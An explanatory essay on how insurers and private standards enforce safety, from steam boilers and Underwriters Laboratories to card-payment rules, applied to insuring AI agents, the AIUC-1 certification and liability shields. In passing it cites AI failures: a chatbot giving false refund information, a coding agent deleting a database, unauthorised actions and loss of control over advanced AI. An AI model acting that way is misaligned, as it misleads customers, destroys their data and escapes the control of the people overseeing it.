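Suppose a company pays $400,000 a year for insurance, or $300,000 if it meets a safety standard that costs $80,000 a year to follow. Following the standard saves it $20,000 a year, so it has a reason to comply even if it doesn't care about safety. The insurer can afford the discount if the standard prevents an average of at least $100,000 a year in claims, for example by cutting the yearly chance of a $10 million claim from 3% to 2%. If the company's bank or customers require it to have insurance, the insurer can go further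 and refuse to cover it unless it meets the standard.

### Steam boilers

In 1880, 170 steam boilers exploded in the United States, killing 259 people, according to an insurer's records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*. *The True Harnessing of Steam*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), counts more than 2,000 explosions in that decade. The country had about 100,000 boilers by 1890, so on average at least one in 500 exploded each year.

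Fressoz's *The Political Economy of Safety Standards* traces boiler insurance to Britain, where the government relied on industrialists to regulate themselves while France imposed safety standards. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the business to the United States in 1866. Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting*, written about 1916, reports that boiler insurers spent about half of their premiums on inspection. In 1915, inspectors found 178,992 defects and judged 22,077 of them dangerous. Fitch reported that inspections reduced losses relative to premiums, so insurers had a financial reason to keep doing them.

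Insurers' inspectors also examined boilers more thoroughly than the law required. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* describes a plate so corroded that an inspector's hammer went through it. Inspectors found many similar cases in places with compulsory annual inspections, because the law there required only a pressure test with water. Brennan's *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years* recounts that Hartford wrote its own boiler specifications in 1888 and the manufacturers' association adopted them the next year.

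On 20 March 1905, a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people. Hartford had insured and inspected the boiler since 1891, and an inspector had passed it less than three months before the explosion. *The Brockton Boiler Explosion* (1905), published in Hartford's own magazine, attributes the explosion to a crack hidden where two plates overlapped, which no known test could find. Hartford had an interest in that conclusion, but state inspectors told the inquest the same thing.

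Insurers already knew that overlapping seams could crack in this way but still covered such boilers. One reason may be that they had little at stake, and so little reason to demand a safer but more expensive design. According to Fitch's figures, insurers had long considered about $5,000 the proper average cover for a boiler, whereas the explosion destroyed about $250,000 of property.

The public outcry led Massachusetts to set up a Board of Boiler Rules, and ASME produced a national code in 1914. Some manufacturers opposed it, and one accused ASME of trying to sabotage his company. States then began writing the code into law. In 2005, after 30 years and 20 bills, South Carolina became the last state to pass a boiler law, according to the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors. The state's law accepts the latest edition of the ASME code for new boilers and lets owners use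 an insurer's certificate as proof of inspection.

It is hard to tell how much insurers and the code improved safety, because steel and boiler design were improving too. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) examines a similar question for steamboats. An 1852 federal law sharply reduced explosions at first, but boilers had been getting safer per passenger-mile since the beginning.

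### Underwriters Laboratories

Electricity brought a new fire hazard, and in 1894 property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) to test electrical equipment. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), UL's mark became an informal condition for insurance, and shops and wholesalers looked for it too. Local electrical codes in many places later required certified products, which gave the mark legal force.

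One example is a device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in a circuit. UL investigated the technology in 1995 and published a standard in 1996, and the 1999 edition of the US National Electrical Code included a requirement for the devices. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving an electrical failure fell 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019.

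The device probably explains only a small part of that fall. The code applied mainly to new homes, and at first only to bedroom circuits. Home fires of all kinds also fell by nearly a fifth over the same period.

Private approval requirements can also keep a good product off the market. In 1961, the US Supreme Court allowed a maker of gas burners to pursue an antitrust claim after gas companies refused to supply gas for its burner, which lacked the gas association's seal of approval. The maker said that the association's tests were not objective and that competitors influenced the decision.

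### Payment cards

In December 2004, the main card networks published a common security standard, PCI DSS, for businesses that handle card numbers. The networks enforce it through a chain of contracts. A network can fine the bank that processes a shop's card payments, and the bank passes the fine on to the shop. A shop that still refuses to comply can lose the ability to take cards. Large merchants generally need an outside assessment each year, while most small ones assess themselves.

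Visa put more pressure on large merchants in December 2006. It offered banks $20 million in rewards and threatened fines of up to $25,000 a month for each merchant that missed the deadline. The share of the largest American merchants that had shown they complied rose from about 12% in 2006 to 77% at the end of 2007.

Verizon, which sells security assessments, found that only 28% of the organisations it studied in 2019 fully maintained compliance, down from 55% in 2016. Passing an assessment did not guarantee security. The retailer Target passed one in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing 40 million card numbers from it.

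After an earlier theft, Visa said that no breached company had been compliant with the standard when it was breached. This is weak evidence that the standard works, because an investigator who looks hard enough after a breach can usually find a lapse. Finding one also lets the card network blame the merchant instead of asking whether the standard was good enough.

The networks later tried a simpler approach to counterfeit cards. From October 2015, when either the shop or the card's issuer had adopted chip technology and the other had not, the one without it had to pay for counterfeit fraud. Visa reported that by March 2019 such fraud had fallen 87% at American shops that had switched to chip readers. Some criminals moved to online fraud, where the chip gives no protection, so the fall in total fraud was much smaller.

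### What insurers need

In all these cases, losses were frequent enough to price, a test gave at least some indication of who would suffer them, and the enforcer bore part of the loss or acted for those who did. The card networks, for example, were protecting the banks that paid for much of the fraud. Everyday business losses from AI meet these three conditions much better than catastrophic losses do.

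| Condition | Everyday AI losses | AI catastrophes |
|---|---|---|
| Losses frequent enough to price | Partly, but old data soon becomes misleading | No |
| A test that predicts loss | For some faults | Unproven |
| An enforcer who bears the loss | Yes, up to the policy limit | Only a small part |

Everyday losses include a chatbot that promises a refund the company doesn't offer, or a coding agent that deletes a database. Trout and colleagues report that recorded AI incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while use grew about 4.5-fold a year. Recorded incidents per use so fell by about 80% over the two years, though they warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions.

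An insurer needs many claims before it can tell whether a standard works. In the earlier example, the standard cuts a company's yearly chance of a claim from 3% to 2%. With 100 companies that follow the standard and 100 that don't, the insurer expects two claims a year from the first group and three from the second. In about four years out of ten, the companies that follow the standard will have at least as many claims as those that don't. With 10,000 companies in each group, that would almost never happen. But few AI insurers are likely to have that many customers before the technology changes again.

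Insurers could test products instead of waiting for claims. Trout and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted text from several companies' models. The models had similar abilities, but the results varied widely, apparently because their safeguards differed. Such tests can distinguish riskier products from safer ones, but insurers still need to show that the scores predict claims.

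AI losses can also hit many customers at once. Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business use, so one faulty model could cause thousands of claims. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model for now. That protects insurers but gives them little reason to check the frontier developer's work.

Competition between insurers can weaken enforcement too. If one insurer demands strict precautions, a customer can switch to another that requires less. Trout and colleagues think this delayed basic security measures in cyber insurance until a surge of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021 made insurers stricter. A shop can't avoid a card network's rules as easily, because it would lose the customers who use that network's cards.

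### Losses too large to insure

Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. A precaution that removes the danger is worth $100 million a year to society. If the developer's policy pays at most $50 million, the precaution saves the insurer an average of only $50,000 a year, so the insurer won't cut the premium by more than that. Brockton's insurers had the same problem on a smaller scale.

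Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to provide limited cover for AI catastrophes below about $50 billion and almost none above that. They class an AI-enabled biological attack or a loss of control over advanced AI among the larger disasters. Developers' liability doesn't fully make up for the missing cover, because a company can't pay more than it has.

Nuclear power gives some reason for optimism about insurers. In the 1970s, they had little accident data but estimated one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years. A government report estimated one in 20,000, but later experience showed that the insurers were roughly right. Insurers also employed engineers to inspect the plants. But reactors changed much more slowly than AI does.

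Under US law, private insurers pay about the first $500 million of damages from a nuclear accident, and reactor owners together pay about the next $13 billion, whichever plant has the accident. The federal government steps in if damages exceed that total. Each owner therefore has a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. A similar fund for AI could give frontier developers a reason to enforce a standard on one another, but only a few companies would share the bill, and a large enough disaster could cost more than they can pay.

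### Exclusions and specialist cover

Many insurers first responded to AI by trying to avoid covering it. Most existing policies don't mention AI, so they may cover losses it causes even though the insurer didn't charge for that risk. Insurers asked for a way to exclude these losses, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Verisk, a data company whose standard forms many insurers use, made optional exclusions available from January 2026.

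The Insurance Services Office's form *Exclusion* (2025) removes cover for injury or property damage "arising out of" generative AI. The exclusion applies however safe the system is, so following a standard doesn't restore the cover. The exclusion can still encourage adoption of a standard indirectly, by sending companies to specialist insurers who ask for one.

The exclusions have not removed AI from ordinary insurance. The law firm Jones Day (2026) points out that other policies, such as those for cyberattacks or professional errors, may still pay for some AI losses. Trout and colleagues report that in March 2026 more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still in policies that didn't mention AI agents. Specialist policies had limits of up to $50 million, but they were expensive and often narrow.

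### AIUC-1

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is trying to do for AI agents what UL did for electrical goods. It launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors (Fortune, 2025). Its standard, AIUC-1, covers problems such as leaked data, invented answers and unauthorised actions. Companies are audited every year and repeat the technical tests every quarter.

The voice-AI company ElevenLabs was the first to obtain insurance based on AIUC-1 certification, according to Insurtech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. The tests include more than 5,000 simulated attacks. Customers may matter as much as insurers in spreading the standard. In June 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry group, began letting certified companies show the AIUC-1 mark in its security registry, where business buyers can look for it.

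In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out several weaknesses in AIUC-1. The standard doesn't define "AI agent", so the company seeking a certificate decides which product to submit, and it also chooses its auditor. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with the credit-rating agencies that inflated their ratings before the 2008 financial crisis while being paid by the companies they rated.

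AIUC's founders reply that the company would lose money if certified agents caused many claims. This is a good answer if AIUC bears enough of each loss, but companies that sell insurance often pass most of the risk to larger insurers. AIUC also gains from each certificate immediately, while claims may come years later. Publishing data on insurance claims for certified and uncertified agents would help outsiders judge whether certified agents are less risky.

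AIUC-1 also doesn't cover the companies that supply the underlying models. It can push a business to limit what its customer-service agent may do, but it can't make a frontier developer test a new model for dangerous abilities.

### A standard revised every quarter

*Underwriting the Agent Economy*, published in July 2026, sets out a plan for insuring AI agents. The paper discloses that its lead author works for AIUC, and other contributors come from insurers, universities, OpenAI and Anthropic. Under the plan, insurers would share incident records, agree on policy wording, test agents regularly and base prices partly on the results. A company that failed an audit would have time to fix the faults before a second audit. If it didn't fix them, the insurer could raise its premium or refuse to renew its policy.

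The researchers argue that standards must either change as fast as the technology or be so abstract that they give little guidance. They compare four existing documents.

| Document | Revision | Offers a certificate | Requires a minimum test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Probably every five years | Yes | No |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Every few years | No | No |
| STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance | Unknown | Yes | No |
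| AIUC-1 | Every quarter | Yes | Yes |

If the length of task an agent can complete doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold in a quarter and about 33,000-fold in five years. ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard, so it should go out of date more slowly than a test, but it doesn't mention invented answers. AIUC-1 requires specific safeguards against them and a test by an outside evaluator.

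Frequent revision also has drawbacks. Two certificates issued nine months apart may mean different things, and a small company may struggle to keep up. No broad committee has to approve AIUC's changes, so a bad one is harder to stop.

Insurers' claims data could help standards writers decide what to revise. American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists pooled claims records and used them to develop safer practices. Insurers then cut premiums by 15% to 25% for doctors who adopted those practices. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, though better equipment also contributed. AI insurers would have to learn much faster. Trout and colleagues warn that claims data can take a year or more to reach standards writers, by which time many of the lessons are out of date.

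### How courts use standards

In an American negligence case, a court may weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would probably have prevented. Suppose a $1 million safeguard would have cut the chance of a $500 million loss by one percentage point. It would have saved $5 million on average, so a company that left it out was probably negligent. A published standard can help the injured person prove that the company could have known about the safeguard and that it was practical. A company that followed the standard can cite its compliance as evidence of care.

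Following common practice is not a complete defence. In a case decided by a US federal appeals court in 1932, two tugs had lost their barges in a storm. They had missed weather warnings because they had no reliable radios. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but the court still held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. An AI developer could lose a case even if it did everything its competitors did.

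People who write a standard can also be liable. In 2000, an appeals court in Washington State upheld a verdict against a swimming-pool trade association after a teenager was paralysed diving into a pool that met its standard. The association had learned of the danger but had not changed the standard. The risk of liability gives standards bodies a reason to keep their documents current, but it may also discourage some organisations from writing safety standards.

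American courts rely much more on NIST's cybersecurity framework than on ISO/IEC 27001, apparently because NIST's is free and comes from a government agency. Trout and colleagues expect courts to treat AI standards the same way. If they are right, a certificate may count for less in court than the test records behind it. Those records can also hurt a company, for example if they show that it found a fault and released the product anyway. Some companies therefore let lawyers limit what investigators write down, which makes it harder for others to learn from an accident.

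Courts are also slow. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer false information about refunds. A Canadian tribunal did not order the airline to pay until February 2024, even though the claim was small and the facts were simple. A judgment on a frontier model may come after the developer has replaced it several times.

### Legal protection for certified developers

Some lawmakers and researchers want to make it harder to sue companies that follow a standard. Ohio has done this for cybersecurity since 2018. A business that reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's, has a defence against certain lawsuits over a data breach. When a framework changes, the business generally has a year to follow the new version.

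An early version of a 2025 California bill, SB 813, would have given AI developers a similar defence if a private body had certified them. Trout and colleagues describe a related proposal in which the government would license independent organisations to write standards and audit AI products. If a product passed, courts would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care. The government could withdraw the licence of an organisation whose standards or audits were poor.

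Protecting developers from liability if they meet a standard would give them a strong reason to adopt it and make their legal duties clearer. It could also reward the wrong conduct if the standard is out of date. Suppose a certified developer discovers a new danger that the standard doesn't mention, and a $2 million fix would prevent $10 million of expected harm. The developer would save money by fixing the problem if it were liable for the harm, but if its certificate protected it completely, it would save $2 million by doing nothing.

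A presumption that victims can overturn would be safer than full immunity. In this example, the developer would still have a reason to fix the problem if victims had more than a 20% chance of winning. Lawmakers could raise that chance by removing the protection when a developer knowingly ignored a serious danger. They could also make the protection expire unless the standards body had recently reviewed the standard. Ohio's one-year allowance would be generous for AI, since the length of tasks that AI agents can complete could grow eightfold in that time.

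Full immunity would also weaken insurers as enforcers. If nobody could sue a certified developer, its liability insurer would have no claims to pay and no reason to check whether the standard still worked.
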